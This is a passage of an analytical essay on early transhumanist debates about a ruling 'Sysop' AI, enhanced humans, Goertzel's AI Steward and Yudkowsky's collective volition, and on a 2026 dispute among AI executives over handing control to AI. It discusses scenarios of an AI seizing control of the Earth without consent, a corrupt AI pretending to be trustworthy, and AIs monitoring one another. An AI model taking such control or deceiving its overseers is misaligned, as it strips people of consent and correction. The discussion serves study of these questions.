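| 100 independent societies | 63 per cent chance that everyone falls | 63 per cent chance that at least one society falls, but the others survive |
| One Sysop | 1 per cent chance that everyone falls | 1 per cent chance that everyone falls |

If an aggressor can conquer everyone, the Sysop is much safer than separate societies. If defences hold, each person faces the same 1 per cent risk either way, but with separate societies most of humanity almost certainly survives. Yudkowsky prefers a Sysop even then, because one evil society, the hell polis, could create more victims than all the others have citizens.

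It is also doubtful that the chances are independent. A hundred superintelligences that share a design may share its flaws, in which case they will probably all be safe or all be dangerous. They might also watch one another and stop an aggressor early. Before any of them raised its defences, they could agree to admit inspectors, which would expose a hell polis without giving one ruler control of everything. This would work only if the early societies could make every latecomer sign the agreement.

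A Sysop also has to stay good. If it had a 1 per cent chance of going wrong in each century, the chance of a failure within ten thousand years would again be 63 per cent. Yudkowsky expected a Friendly AI to find and correct its own errors, so the risk might fall as it matured, but this calculation is not evidence that it would.

Yudkowsky did not always assume that the odds were good. In March 2000, arguing against people who would rather upload themselves and fight for control, he guessed that a trusted Sysop might have only a 30 per cent chance of working. If a thousand people each tried to become the dominant power, he reasoned, each would have a 0.1 per cent chance of winning. For someone who wants to survive, 30 per cent is better, but it also means a 70 per cent chance of failure for everyone at once, which is a strong reason to look for a third option. When his opponent suggested mutually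 assured destruction, Yudkowsky answered that it would not work for nanotechnology, let alone for superhuman minds.

In August 2001, Anders Sandberg proposed a third option, a society that never settles down, in which disasters happen but countermeasures keep emerging. He admitted that this was messy and hard to analyse. He considered the Sysop an enlightened despot in a science-fiction setting, with the despot's usual problem of needing accurate information about what everybody wants. To get it, the Sysop would have to process about as much information as the rest of society, and grow whenever anything else became more complex. Some threats might also be undecidable, meaning that no finite computation could determine whether they were dangerous. If the Sysop encountered one and it proved fatal, people might die because the Sysop had kept them from spreading out.

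Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute replied that the Sysop would only have to be as intelligent as the most complex being in its territory, and might send copies of itself wherever that territory expanded. It could simulate anything unfamiliar to see how that thing behaves. This is a weak answer to the problem of undecidable threats, because a simulation shows what something has done so far and cannot always show that it will never do harm. A detailed enough simulation of a person may also be a person.

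Atkins had a better reply to Sandberg's alternative. He wrote that humanity's survival of nuclear weapons so far did not mean it would survive once six billion individuals had far greater powers. People can develop countermeasures after a disaster only if some of them survive it.

### Objections as questions of fact

Yudkowsky did not want programmers to choose between a Sysop and a coalition of polises. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he treated the Sysop as desirable only as a means to good results. If somebody showed that independent societies would produce neither aggressors nor hell polises, or that a Sysop would not help, he would no longer have a reason to want one.

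He listed four objections:

- No single entity can be trusted with power.
- It is unsafe to put all one's eggs in one basket.
- It is morally unacceptable to impose any one underlying moral rule, including this one.
- The frustration of people who hate Sysops would outweigh the frustration of people in hell polises.

He called all four "factual statements", whose truth the Guide would determine, and accepted that they would lead a Friendly AI to choose many independent civilisations if they were true.

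This is a reasonable reply to the worry about putting all our eggs in one basket, since a superintelligence could probably estimate the risks better than its critics. It is less reassuring about trust, because the AI would be investigating itself, and a corrupt one might conclude, or pretend, that it was trustworthy. Jeff Bone, a subscriber to the SL4 list, raised a related problem in December 2001. Atkins had written that if the AI stayed Friendly, it would not choose to become something that was not worth the risks. Bone thought this was tautological. It follows from the meaning of "Friendly", but does not help anyone find out whether a particular AI is still Friendly.

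The objection about a single moral rule is a moral claim. The results of imposing one rule may be relevant, but they settle the question only for someone who already believes that only results matter. Bone also objected to Atkins's description of the goal as "the most perfect universe possible", because people might never agree on what that was. Bone saw a permanent trade-off between safety and liberty, and pointed to the loss of civil liberties after the terrorist attacks of 11 September that year. A Guide could tell people exactly how much safety they would gain by giving up a particular freedom, but they might still disagree about whether to do so.

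Weighing the frustration of people who hate Sysops raises the same difficulty. The Guide could measure their unhappiness and the suffering of victims in a hell polis, but someone has to decide whether one can outweigh the other. Yudkowsky hoped to avoid most of the conflict by making the Sysop invisible to anyone who disliked the appearance of interference. Such a person could do anything with their own matter, but would get an "illegal operation" error if they tried to turn it into a laser aimed at somebody's house. This would satisfy people who dislike being disturbed, but not those who object to having a ruler.

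### Consent

In Yudkowsky's sequence, the Sysop takes control of the Earth in the third step, and people choose whether to upload, stay or wait in the fourth. Every option comes with the Sysop, so someone may object that nobody asked them whether they wanted it, even if every prediction about it is favourable. Similarly, a surgeon who removes a tumour from a competent adult who has refused the operation does wrong even if the patient recovers, however good the odds were.

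Yudkowsky's best answer is the hell polis, a society that tortures people who never consented to it. Leaving every society alone would also impose something terrible on people without asking them. This is a strong reason to stop torture, by force if necessary, but a much weaker reason to put the whole Solar System under one authority before anyone has had a chance to suggest another way of stopping it.

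Yudkowsky also thought that people objected to a Sysop partly by instinct. In December 2001, he argued that humans imagine any powerful mind as a tribal chief who will boss them around, even if it has no wish to. Damien Broderick had been suggesting other names for the Sysop, such as "Custodian" and "Steward", but found the idea "rather offensive" under any name. Yudkowsky may have been right about the source of such feelings, but people can also have a good reason to want a say in how they live.

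Yudkowsky did not trust humanity to make the decision either. In September 2000 the Extropians list discussed the "Earthweb", a proposed system that would use markets and reputations to combine the judgement of people around the world. Yudkowsky expected its first versions to produce six billion people shouting their prejudices. He considered control over all matter too much power for any group of humans, "even (or especially) an entire planetary group", because even benevolent people were not intelligent enough to use it. This is another prediction about results. It may be true, and it explains why his sequence contains no vote, but it does not show that people have no right to one.

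His reply therefore does not answer the objection from consent, although a Guide could partly meet it. Since it could reach everyone on Earth, it could protect them for a fixed period, explain the alternatives, and ask each person whether the arrangement should continue. Six billion people would never agree unanimously, so some would have to live under a system they had rejected, as minorities do in every democracy. But voters in a democracy can change their minds later. Atkins compared the Sysop to the United States Constitution, which prevents certain things without limiting what develops on top of it. Americans can amend their Constitution, whereas Atkins left it to the Sysop to reconsider the arrangement if it turned out to be a failure.

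### The dispute of November 2026

A quarter of a century later, the leaders of AI companies were arguing publicly about handing decisions to superintelligent AI. On 18 November 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he and its president, Greg Brockman, agreed that giving AI control would be a "terrible idea", according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). Earlier that month he had said that curing cancer in exchange for losing "all agency and control and voice in the future" was "a terrible sales pitch", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* reported. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

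Three days later Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, described such remarks as a response to a view common inside Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. According to unnamed sources, some employees there thought that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Their reasoning, which was close to Yudkowsky's, was that if machines have proved better than people at curing the sick and averting disasters, keeping them from taking charge makes no sense and may even be wrong.

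Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February about life-and-death decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But he had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if humans made worse decisions.

Amodei replied the same day in a post that NDTV Profit reprinted in *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". He wrote that supporters of autocracy had claimed for millennia that it makes better decisions than democracy, and that even if they were right, society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He thought the same argument applied "word for word" to government by AI.

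That is a strict form of the objection from consent. Amodei grants, for the sake of argument, that the ruler might decide better than the people, so nothing a Transition Guide discovered about its own competence could refute him. The word "never" makes his principle demanding, though, because it would rule out a temporary Sysop that people had not agreed to beforehand, even if that were the only way to prevent extinction.

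Amodei distinguished government from tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. He called his view of automating these tasks "mixed" and did not think it differed much from that of other companies. He accused some rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they repeated slogans such as "human control and agency" without making different products. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, sided with him against the slogans, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*.

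The distinction is hardest to maintain when the task is building more powerful AI, because people who no longer understand how their AI works may be unable to govern it. Amodei recognised this and wrote that such work might have to be limited, and that Anthropic did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build its successors without meaningful human supervision. The Straits Times noted that he did not say where the line should be. It also quoted Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, in which the company wrote that each new version of Claude "directly accelerates development of the next".

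Altman, Wang and Amodei all rejected a handover in public, so much of the later argument was about whether they meant it and what they would do instead. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought one could reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with Amodei's earlier statements, but thought the companies had no workable alternative and summed up their position as "The Plan is No Plan". He knew of only one alternative to a handover that wasn't at least as bad, which was not to build superintelligence.

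In TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*, Altman named two ways in which AI could go badly wrong. People might cede control to machines and be unable to recover it, or one person, company or country might become far too powerful. He thought it much better to have several AI efforts competing. Competition protects people from a single bad ruler, but it also creates more chances for someone to build a dangerous AI. To manage this risk, the computer scientist Boaz Barak has suggested using well-behaved AIs to monitor the others and keep any misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. Mowshowitz replied that this would require a cap on the speed of progress, which Barak did not know how to set.

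Competition could also lead to a handover of control that nobody chose. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described this in *The Silent Consensus*, an essay on OpenAI's website that gives Ball's own views. Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and invest money better than people can. If human managers only slow it down, its owners have a strong incentive to let the AI systems run it, and rivals have to do the same. Eventually the economy may serve machines as much as people. Humans might still live well if the machines valued them highly, but they would have no guarantee of a six-billionth share each.

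Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* raised the objection about consent against the AI companies. It said "No one voted for this" and argued that a democratic process would have to start by asking whether to build such AI at all. Anthropic had consulted about 1,000 Americans on the principles that guide Claude, but the company decided what to do with their answers. In September 2026 Amodei told CBS that a combination of democratically elected governments might provide "some kind of joint governance", which he expected to take years to arrange.

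## Other candidates for the guide: enhanced humans, a steward and the collective will

Instead of a Transition Guide, some people wanted humans to become superintelligent themselves, so that nobody would have to trust a machine. Others wanted an AI that would hold everyone back until they were ready. By 2004, Yudkowsky wanted the first AI to act on the combined wishes of humanity.

### Amplifying human intelligence

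In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge called the human route "intelligence amplification". He argued that people become more intelligent, in some sense, whenever they can access or share information better. He wrote that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. He thought amplification was very likely a much easier road to superhuman intelligence than AI alone, because engineers could build on working human minds without first having to find out what a mind is.

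Some of the projects he suggested were ordinary computer science. Chess tournaments could admit teams of a human and a computer, and office networks could help a committee think as a single "combination organism". Other projects involved biology, such as connecting nerves to chips in artificial limbs. He noted that a direct link to the brain would help stroke patients who otherwise have to pick words from menus, even if it carried only 100 bits (about a dozen letters) per second.

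Before the singularity, people would guide themselves with better tools. Vinge hoped that afterwards humans would be their own successors, and that the memory of their origins would soften any injustice. The enhanced humans would treat unaltered people kindly, and might even let them feel like the masters of godlike slaves.

Vinge also gave the main objection to enhancing humans. One of his reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge added that evolution has taught humans to see competition as deadly. He thought a mind built from nothing might be much kinder than an enhanced human. He also doubted that memory would be enough. A mind that lives forever has to keep growing to avoid repeating itself, and he wondered how much sympathy it would then have for the person it used to be. If it has little, it may have even less for people who never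 changed.

Another problem is that amplified humans may outperform machines only for a while, as human-computer teams did in chess. Garry Kasparov played a match with computer assistance in 1998, and for some years a good player with a computer could beat a computer alone. Programs have since improved so much that a human partner now adds very little.

### A club that uploads together

In September 1998 Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that superhuman minds might take humanity apart for its atoms, but that he still considered the singularity the only sane course. Another member, D. den Otter, invited readers to a separate list for discussing practical ways to prepare for the singularity and survive it (*Singularity mailing list*, 1998).

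Den Otter had posted a plan the day before for transhumanists to watch the key technologies, including nanotechnology, AI and brain implants, and to acquire wealth "by any effective means". They would use the money to set up a research facility that would make humans superintelligent by gradually uploading and improving them. Den Otter thought that only a handful of people understood what was coming, and that this gave them a huge advantage. In a follow-up, den Otter proposed a "Singularity Club", whose members would watch one another closely and then all upload and upgrade at the same time.

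Yudkowsky objected that improving human brains would take at least a decade, and he did not count on the world surviving that long. He trusted humans even less than AIs, and he expected the first enhanced humans to build AIs anyway, because designing a new mind is easier than untangling an evolved one. Den Otter answered that people could move into space to escape a war, and that safety mattered more than ease. He granted that Yudkowsky might trust an AI more than he trusted humans, but asked whether he trusted it more than himself.

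Den Otter later weakened the plan unintentionally. In March 1999, another member suggested screening candidates for uploading with lie detectors and an oath of office. Den Otter replied that skilled liars could beat the tests, that rich candidates could bribe the examiners, and that even the kindest person might turn genocidal after an upgrade. If so, members of the club could not trust one another or be sure of their own future behaviour.

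The club also offered no guidance to anyone outside it. Den Otter said everyone was free to join, but expected good uploading technology to remain an expensive prototype until the singularity, and called the fate of everyone else "very uncertain".

### Would the first person across build a Sysop?

By March 2000 the two opponents agreed on much. In a summary that den Otter accepted, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI's motives were a coin flip, since nobody can force a sufficiently advanced mind to do anything. They still disagreed about what a purely selfish person should do. Den Otter would rather fight a thousand equals than one vastly superior mind, because an upload could outwit other uploads or make deals with them.

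Yudkowsky replied on 26 March that the members of a club could not stay equal, because upgrading is "an inherently runaway process". The first to pull ahead would realise that somebody else might write a Sysop, and would hurry to write one first. He put the chance that a balance between superhuman minds would be stable at 20 to 40 per cent, but he saw no way to get there from a basement laboratory without somebody taking the lead.

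Whether the members could stay about equal in ability depends on how the process speeds up. Suppose two of them start an hour apart and their abilities double every day. The leader is always about 3 per cent ahead (2^(1/24) ≈ 1.03), and the other can keep watch on it. Now suppose that the first doubling takes a day and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Mathematically, the leader's abilities become infinite after two days. The leader is about 2 per cent ahead when the second member starts, twice as able an hour before that point, and 61 times as able a minute before it. Yudkowsky's argument is strong if doubling times shrink in this way and much weaker if they stay constant. Neither he nor den Otter had evidence about which to expect.

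Even if one member pulls ahead and builds a Sysop, it still matters whom the Sysop serves. Den Otter imagined "mindless" Sysops that would obey an upload completely. Yudkowsky responded that anyone who could build one safely could also build one to protect humanity, because whom a Sysop serves does not affect whether it works. That may be true, but it also means that the first upload could build a Sysop for its own benefit. Yudkowsky's reply is therefore a good argument against a club of equals, at least if growth accelerates, but it does not show that who goes first is unimportant.

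Yudkowsky also argued that if a person could become superintelligent and keep any part of themselves, it must have been possible to write a Sysop all along. This doesn't follow, because uploading would copy a person's values even if nobody understood them, whereas a programmer writing a Sysop has to turn values into code.

Yudkowsky was more convincing about the danger to the person upgrading. Damage to the right side of the brain can leave patients with a paralysed left arm and no awareness that anything is wrong. They make excuses for not moving the arm and get angry when someone contradicts them. People who rewired their own brains might similarly fail to notice that something had gone wrong. He suggested that even a selfish person might do best to write a Sysop and let it do the upgrading.

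### AI Buddha and AI Big Brother

Goertzel (2004), in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, compared two kinds of guiding AI. He first looked for a principle to guide "Transcension", his term for any fundamental change in the nature of life and mind, whether it takes a day or ten thousand years. An AI that maximised happiness alone might fill the universe with endless pleasure and leave no thought in it. He therefore added growth, meaning an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. But an AI that maximised happiness and growth might well replace humans, because they are not especially good at either. So he added choice, and called the result the principle of Voluntary Joyous Growth.

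Goertzel recognised that the three aims would conflict and need weighting, but gave no weights. He proposed that when two beings want incompatible things, the AI should side with the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth in the universe. For example, a fishing village might stand on the only suitable site for a computer that would house a million contented minds. The villagers' wish to stay would count for something, but they would probably lose their homes. Goertzel also considered a version that respects choice wherever possible and uses the other two aims only to settle conflicts. He liked it less because everyone might choose to spend eternity alone in a video game.

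He also argued that an AI that rewrites itself many times would probably lose a specific rule such as "Don't kill humans" but might keep an abstract principle, and he wanted to test this on simple self-modifying AIs. But the meaning of an abstract principle may change. An AI could go on maximising "happiness" through a thousand rewrites while its idea of happiness gradually changed into something no human would recognise.

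"AI Buddha" was Goertzel's name for an AI that follows Voluntary Joyous Growth and improves itself until it is vastly superintelligent. It would lead the way through the Transcension and help shape what came after.

"AI Big Brother", which he also called the Singularity Steward, would do most of its work before the singularity. It would be somewhat smarter than humans, would not normally improve itself, and would keep human life roughly as it is, with less hunger and disease. It would watch everyone for signs of dangerous technology, perhaps by scanning their brains, and in extreme cases might alter the brains of researchers determined to start a singularity. Otherwise people could live much as they liked, perhaps in small city-states of like-minded citizens. The Steward and a few chosen scientists would study the Transcension slowly and go ahead with it only if the vast majority of humanity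 agreed.

Goertzel tentatively preferred AI Buddha, although he thought it riskier. He proposed first experimenting with AIs below the human level, publishing the results, and teaching as many people as possible what was at stake. If self-improving AI then looked too dangerous, he wanted humanity to build the Steward. Otherwise, he wanted it to build self-improving AIs as fast as possible, and in either case to hope for the best.

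He saw serious problems with both machines. Some power bloc would probably build the Steward to serve its own interests. To reduce that risk, he suggested a "Global Brain Mindplex", an AI that would collect thoughts from people worldwide, combine them, and send the results back for people to think about. With AI Buddha, nobody could guarantee people the choice to go on living as they were. He saw three ways to deal with this, and chose to persuade people to accept the risk rather than lie about it or go ahead against their will.

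He paid less attention to consent when he considered changing people instead. He thought altering human brains to remove the urge to destroy might work, but that too many people would refuse, whereas a small group could build an AI that affected the whole world even if most people disliked the idea. This is an advantage only if the group doesn't need other people's permission, yet choice was one of his three aims.

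### A nanny, and a long conversation

Eight years later, Goertzel and Pitt described a similar machine, an artificial general intelligence (AGI) they called the "AGI Nanny". It would police the world to prevent a premature singularity, then give up control once humanity understood enough to start one with acceptable safety. They asked how such an AI could come to power ethically, but did not answer. It is also unclear who would decide when it should give up control.

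Their other suggestions don't require a ruler. They proposed creating a community of AIs with similar ethics, so that if one went wrong the rest could correct it. They conceded that this would fail if the faulty AI improved itself too fast for the others to respond. They also wanted serious work on AI to begin early, while slow computers still limited its progress and ethical theory had time to keep up.

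Goertzel and Pitt wanted people who disagree to talk at length to find out what values an AI should have. Their model came from Adam Kahane and Peter Senge's *Solving Tough Problems*, which describes a method that helped to end apartheid peacefully in South Africa. Opponents work out several possible futures together in great detail, and come to understand one another by doing so. Goertzel and Pitt wanted a blend in which each side could recognise enough of its own view, rather than an average of everyone's opinions. They admitted that the internet mostly encourages short exchanges between people who already agree.

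### What humanity would want if it knew more

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, which he first called collective volition and later coherent extrapolated volition, gave this job to the AI. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, meaning what he would choose if he knew the facts, is box B.

The AI would work out what everyone alive wants, including what they would want if they thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had "grown up farther together". It would then act where these wishes agreed. A strong and settled preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent, so Yudkowsky did not intend a simple majority vote. He also wanted it to be easier for people's extrapolated wishes to prevent something than to make it happen.

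The Transition Guide was supposed to think about morality for itself and could conclude that all humans were wrong, whereas the new AI had to derive its goals from human minds. Yudkowsky considered it an advantage that humanity would never hand over its destiny to "an external god". In a June 2004 message, he explained that the process of collective volition would also decide what the AI's own code should be, so the volition was not something outside the AI that it would try to satisfy. If humanity's extrapolated wish was to have no such AI, the AI would replace itself or shut down.

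He had also moved from individual wishes to collective ones. He argued that starting with a separate wish for each person would permanently fix the programmers' rules about individuals. Humanity could decide together to let people go their own ways, but could not undo that decision once they had. He gave the example of a six-month-old, who has no wish to grow into an adult human. An AI that served only that child's volition might turn the baby into a very intelligent infant instead.

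Before the singularity, the programmers would define and test the process. They might also appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted result and answer only yes or no. This would be hard, because Yudkowsky expected even a good future to contain something horrifying, much as America in 2000 would have horrified many Americans of 1800. After the singularity, the process might set a few simple background rules for the world, or write something quite different.

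The obvious danger is that the AI may overrule people based on wishes they do not have. Yudkowsky would not believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred protested. He thought different precautions applied to an AI, because humans are bad at predicting what others would want and too fond of interfering. But Fred would be no more able to check the AI's prediction than the politician's.

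### Hibbard's objections

Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, thought the proposal was an improvement but expected it to have no real effect on the future. He argued that a prediction of what people would want is a range of possible futures, and that there may be no single collective will that fits them all. The AI would then not act, and somebody else would build a superintelligence by another method. Yudkowsky had planned for disagreement by requiring the AI to fail "visibly and safely". Hibbard's objection is still strong, because that requirement would protect the world from Yudkowsky's own AI but not from the next one.

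Hibbard also doubted that a small charity could finish before Google, Microsoft or the US Department of Defense, or that the government would let it. He cited George Davida, an engineering professor in Wisconsin who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977 and whom the government threatened with prison if he published his work. Protests led the government to lift its secrecy order within months, and their success supports Hibbard's view that researchers should not stay out of politics.

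Hibbard also objected that Yudkowsky wanted to compute a "final" collective will in advance, whereas a safe AI should keep interacting with people. This is only partly fair, because Yudkowsky meant the process as a starting point and wanted the AI to leave options open where humanity had not yet made up its mind. But under his proposal people would influence the AI largely through its predictions about them, while Hibbard wanted them to take part themselves.

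Goertzel and Pitt also saw no strong reason to expect human wishes to converge. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky later recommended the idea only to builders who are "extremely confident" that they can give an AI complicated goals.

### A population split over uploading

Suppose that 60 per cent of humanity wants to permit uploading, and the other 40 per cent wants to ban it for everyone because they believe it kills the patient and leaves a copy behind. The candidates would handle this dispute very differently.

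| Candidate | Likely result | Who could complain |
|---|---|---|
| Transition Guide with a Sysop | Anyone may upload, and the rest may stay on Earth | Opponents, who think they are watching mass suicide |
| Vinge's amplified humans | No settled rule; those with the best tools have the most influence | People without access to the tools |
| Den Otter's club | Members upload before anyone can stop them | Everyone else |
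| AI Buddha | Uploading is legal if it adds to happiness and growth | Opponents, whose wishes count but can lose |
| Singularity Steward | A ban until the vast majority agrees | Supporters who die waiting |
| Goertzel and Pitt's conversation | A compromise, if the two sides can find one | Anyone who cannot wait |
| Collective volition | Whatever people would want if they knew more | Anyone whose present wish the AI overrules |

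The result is hardest to predict under collective volition. The AI would permit uploading if better knowledge would persuade the opponents that an upload is the same person, and it might ban uploading if better knowledge would persuade the supporters that they were wrong. If the two sides would still disagree, a determined 40 per cent might be enough for a ban, because Yudkowsky's rule required less agreement to prevent something than to do it. But he was already reconsidering that rule when he published it. He also mentioned that everyone might be uploaded "whether they like it or not", as one of the shocking things a good future might contain.

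Permitting uploading and delaying it could both lead to deaths. About 55 million people died each year in the early 2000s, so if uploading saves people, a Steward that waits ten years for a larger majority lets more than half a billion die. If the opponents are right, a Sysop that permits uploading helps billions of people kill themselves.

A long conversation might produce a compromise that lets only dying patients upload at first, since they have the least to lose. Both sides could then see how the uploads behaved. But the opponents expect a perfect copy to remember the patient's childhood and insist that it has survived, so hearing an upload say so would give them no reason to change their minds.

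## Could preparing people decide the outcome?

Most proposals for a guide depended on a few skilled builders and asked little of anyone else. Some members of the mailing lists thought the public's understanding mattered more. In June 2002 the Extropians list was discussing Garry Kasparov, who had said "I don't see how we can exist". List member Lee Corbin called the remark laughable but took it as a sign of the anguish that futuristic subjects cause. In *Kasparov and threats to the singularity*, Moore (2002) answered that people who spend years on such subjects forget that the average person has "absolutely no tools" for dealing with them. Moore thought that philosophers, novelists and screenwriters could help supply those tools, and that history showed how vital such work was.

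Moore's example was the American and French revolutionaries of the eighteenth century, who both admired the Roman republic but learned about it from different works. George Washington loved Joseph Addison's *Cato*, a moralising play about a virtuous Roman politician. The French had Jacques-Louis David's paintings of Romans who plot against one another and execute traitors in their own families. Moore quoted the writer Richard Brookhiser's verdict: "As they showed them, so they reaped".

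The two revolutions differed in many other ways, though. France had bread shortages, a king living in the country and hostile neighbours. David also finished his best-known painting on this theme in 1789, after the revolution had begun, so his work may have reflected the mood in Paris as much as it shaped it.

### The argument

Someone who thinks that preparing people could decide the outcome needs at least three premises:

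1. People's reactions to the singularity affect how it turns out.
2. People have time to act on what they have learned.
3. What they learned beforehand still applies once superhuman minds exist.

If all three are true, preparation probably helps, but they do not show that it decides the outcome. Even if every adult in a country had taken an excellent course on AI, the singularity took ten years, and everything in the course remained true, a laboratory abroad could still give its AI the wrong goals and kill everyone. To rule this out, the argument needs a further premise that is very hard to believe, namely that no mistake by the builders can undo what a prepared public has achieved.

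So the claim that preparing people decides the outcome fails even if its three main premises hold. The premises still need testing, because how much preparation can help depends on whether they are true.

### What public opinion can change

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2001) gave public opinion a limited role. He argued that AI would advance faster relative to other powerful technologies, such as nanotechnology, if many people knew about it and approved of it. He welcomed this because he wanted AI to come first. Approval might also help charities catch up with companies, since donations depend more on public approval than commercial funding does, but he considered this an advantage only if the charities took more care over safety.

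He expected researchers' opinions to have a more direct effect. The more they know about Friendly AI and approve of it, the more likely any project is to attempt it. This matters most in a close race, because any of the leading projects might finish first. If one project is years ahead, only its staff need to understand the problem.

Public disapproval worried him more. He thought it would probably start as a panic, slow down AI research, and discredit Friendly AI along with everything else. But it would hardly slow improvements in computers, which he thought make AI easier to build. He pictured the intelligence a team needs to build an AI as a falling line, and the best current projects as peaks below it. AI arrives when the line touches the highest peak, but the intelligence needed to make the AI Friendly stays the same. So if a panic held back the best projects for ten years while chips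 kept improving, a less able team might succeed first and be unable to make its AI safe.

He worried less about competition, as long as projects had only just enough computing power. He predicted that even a project in a great hurry would spend at least ten times as many hours on the rest of its AI as on Friendliness, so careful teams would lose little time. But with a huge surplus of computing power, a team could succeed by directed evolution, in which a computer tries many variations and keeps the best. Safety would then take up most of the programmers' work, and a team that skipped it would win. He thought humanity might then survive ten leading projects but not a hundred.

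Modern AI is closer to that second case than Yudkowsky hoped, because its developers rely on enormous computing power and compete closely. By his reasoning, this makes it more important that the whole field takes safety seriously, and public opinion can affect whether it does. A company that fears losing customers and recruits has a reason to be careful even when a rival is not.

Yudkowsky also described how public attitudes could influence the design itself, since builders absorb ideas from the people around them. A programmer may find it harder to understand a design that relies on the AI wanting to stay Friendly if everyone talks about AIs as enemies to restrain than if people are used to the idea of independent AIs. An anti-technology group could avoid this harm by warning only about realistic dangers, but he thought it "spectacularly unlikely" that such a group would exist.

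Public attitudes can now affect AI more directly. Language models learn from what millions of people have written, and companies adjust them using people's ratings of their answers, so someone who has never met an AI researcher may have a tiny influence on how a model behaves. But the public doesn't decide the model's goals this way, because the company chooses which text and ratings to use and what to reward. Yudkowsky still seems mostly right that the public can affect who builds the AI, how fast and in what climate of opinion, but that much of the outcome depends on the builders' skill.

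Yudkowsky also thought that public misinformation had "a good chance of peaking at the worst possible time". He concluded that Friendly AI should arrive soon after computers become fast enough for it, though the same concern could also be a reason to educate people early. A quick arrival would leave less time for misinformation to spread, but also less time for teaching.

### Kurzweil's audiences

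In June 2002, Ben Goertzel praised Ray Kurzweil for helping people to understand the singularity, and added that Kurzweil surely wanted to nudge it in a better direction, one less polluted by fear and incomprehension. Yudkowsky disagreed about the motive. In his experience, Kurzweil considered an argument won when the audience believed that the singularity would happen, and saw any suggestion that people could influence it as a weakness in his case. Yudkowsky thought Kurzweil wanted to present a future that was both certain and good, but if people can improve the outcome by acting, it may be worse if they don't.

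Four days earlier, Kurzweil had answered questions from the public in an online discussion, *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (2002). A programmer asked how to take part in research leading to the singularity. Kurzweil replied that it would emerge from thousands of smaller advances in fields such as brain research and molecular computing, and that there was no single study of it. He did not suggest a project to join or a danger to work on.

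Yudkowsky asked Kurzweil and Vinge what they would say to the team that first enhanced a human or built a self-improving AI, if its members were in the chatroom. Kurzweil doubted that there would be a clear threshold, then offered "Respect your elders". Vinge found it hard to think of safety advice that was sure to work, but he bet that arms races against the clock were the most likely to end in "hellish disasters". A team could act on Vinge's answer, for example by agreeing with its rivals not to race.

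These replies support Yudkowsky's criticism, but Kurzweil did not always talk as if the outcome were certain. In the same discussion he called an unstoppable engineered virus a grave danger and said people would need antiviral technology in time. He also treated computer viruses as a test of how well society can handle things that copy themselves. That is advice about what to prepare for, though he gave it to a general audience.

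Yudkowsky conceded that Kurzweil probably did more good than harm. Someone who liked Kurzweil's safe, unalarming version of the Singularity might search the web for the term and find Yudkowsky's institute. But he considered such benefits accidental. He would question Kurzweil's claim to altruism until Kurzweil urged students to enter relevant professions or gave some money to brain-modelling research.

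According to *Creating Friendly AI*, approval of AI speeds up its development and may bring money to charities that work on it. Kurzweil's books and talks could have both effects even if he only wanted to be right about the future. His intent matters in deciding how much praise he deserves, but not in estimating those effects.

A stronger complaint is about what Kurzweil taught. Yudkowsky thought that Kurzweil was describing ordinary technological progress under another name. Kurzweil expected machines to pass human intelligence by 2029, but did not expect technology to "tear the fabric of human understanding" until the 2040s. At another meeting, Yudkowsky had asked him why AIs that think a million times faster than people would not speed up technology. According to Yudkowsky, Kurzweil answered that such AIs were another reason to expect computers to keep improving on schedule. If a superhuman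 AI would transform the world within months, Kurzweil's readers were preparing for the wrong event, because they would expect more than ten years between the first such machine and the upheaval.

Kurzweil also expected superintelligences to serve unenhanced humans, using a trivial part of their abilities, and to honour them as ancestors. Gardner Dozois, the magazine editor who hosted the discussion, asked why they would bother. Vinge recalled an answer Yudkowsky had once given, that their designers would have built them to like people. On that view, good treatment depends on the designers' work, and people who simply expect to be treated well have less reason to ask whether anyone is doing that work.

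### Before anyone has time to panic

In August 1999 a newcomer to the Extropians list asked what people meant by surviving the singularity. Eugene Leitl said that getting there meant crossing a sea of turmoil. Yudkowsky said this was untrue. He wrote that with a worldwide computer network, some open-source code for a seed AI, and a laboratory of the nanotechnology company Zyvex with a badly secured internet connection, "the whole thing will be over before anyone has time to panic", though he added, "Or at least that's the idea."

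If he was right, no preparation that requires people to respond during the singularity could work. In the discussion that followed, a critic said it was foolish to rely on the best case, in which the first superhuman mind holds everything back until everyone has joined. The first such mind might not even be human. Yudkowsky asked what the critic proposed instead.

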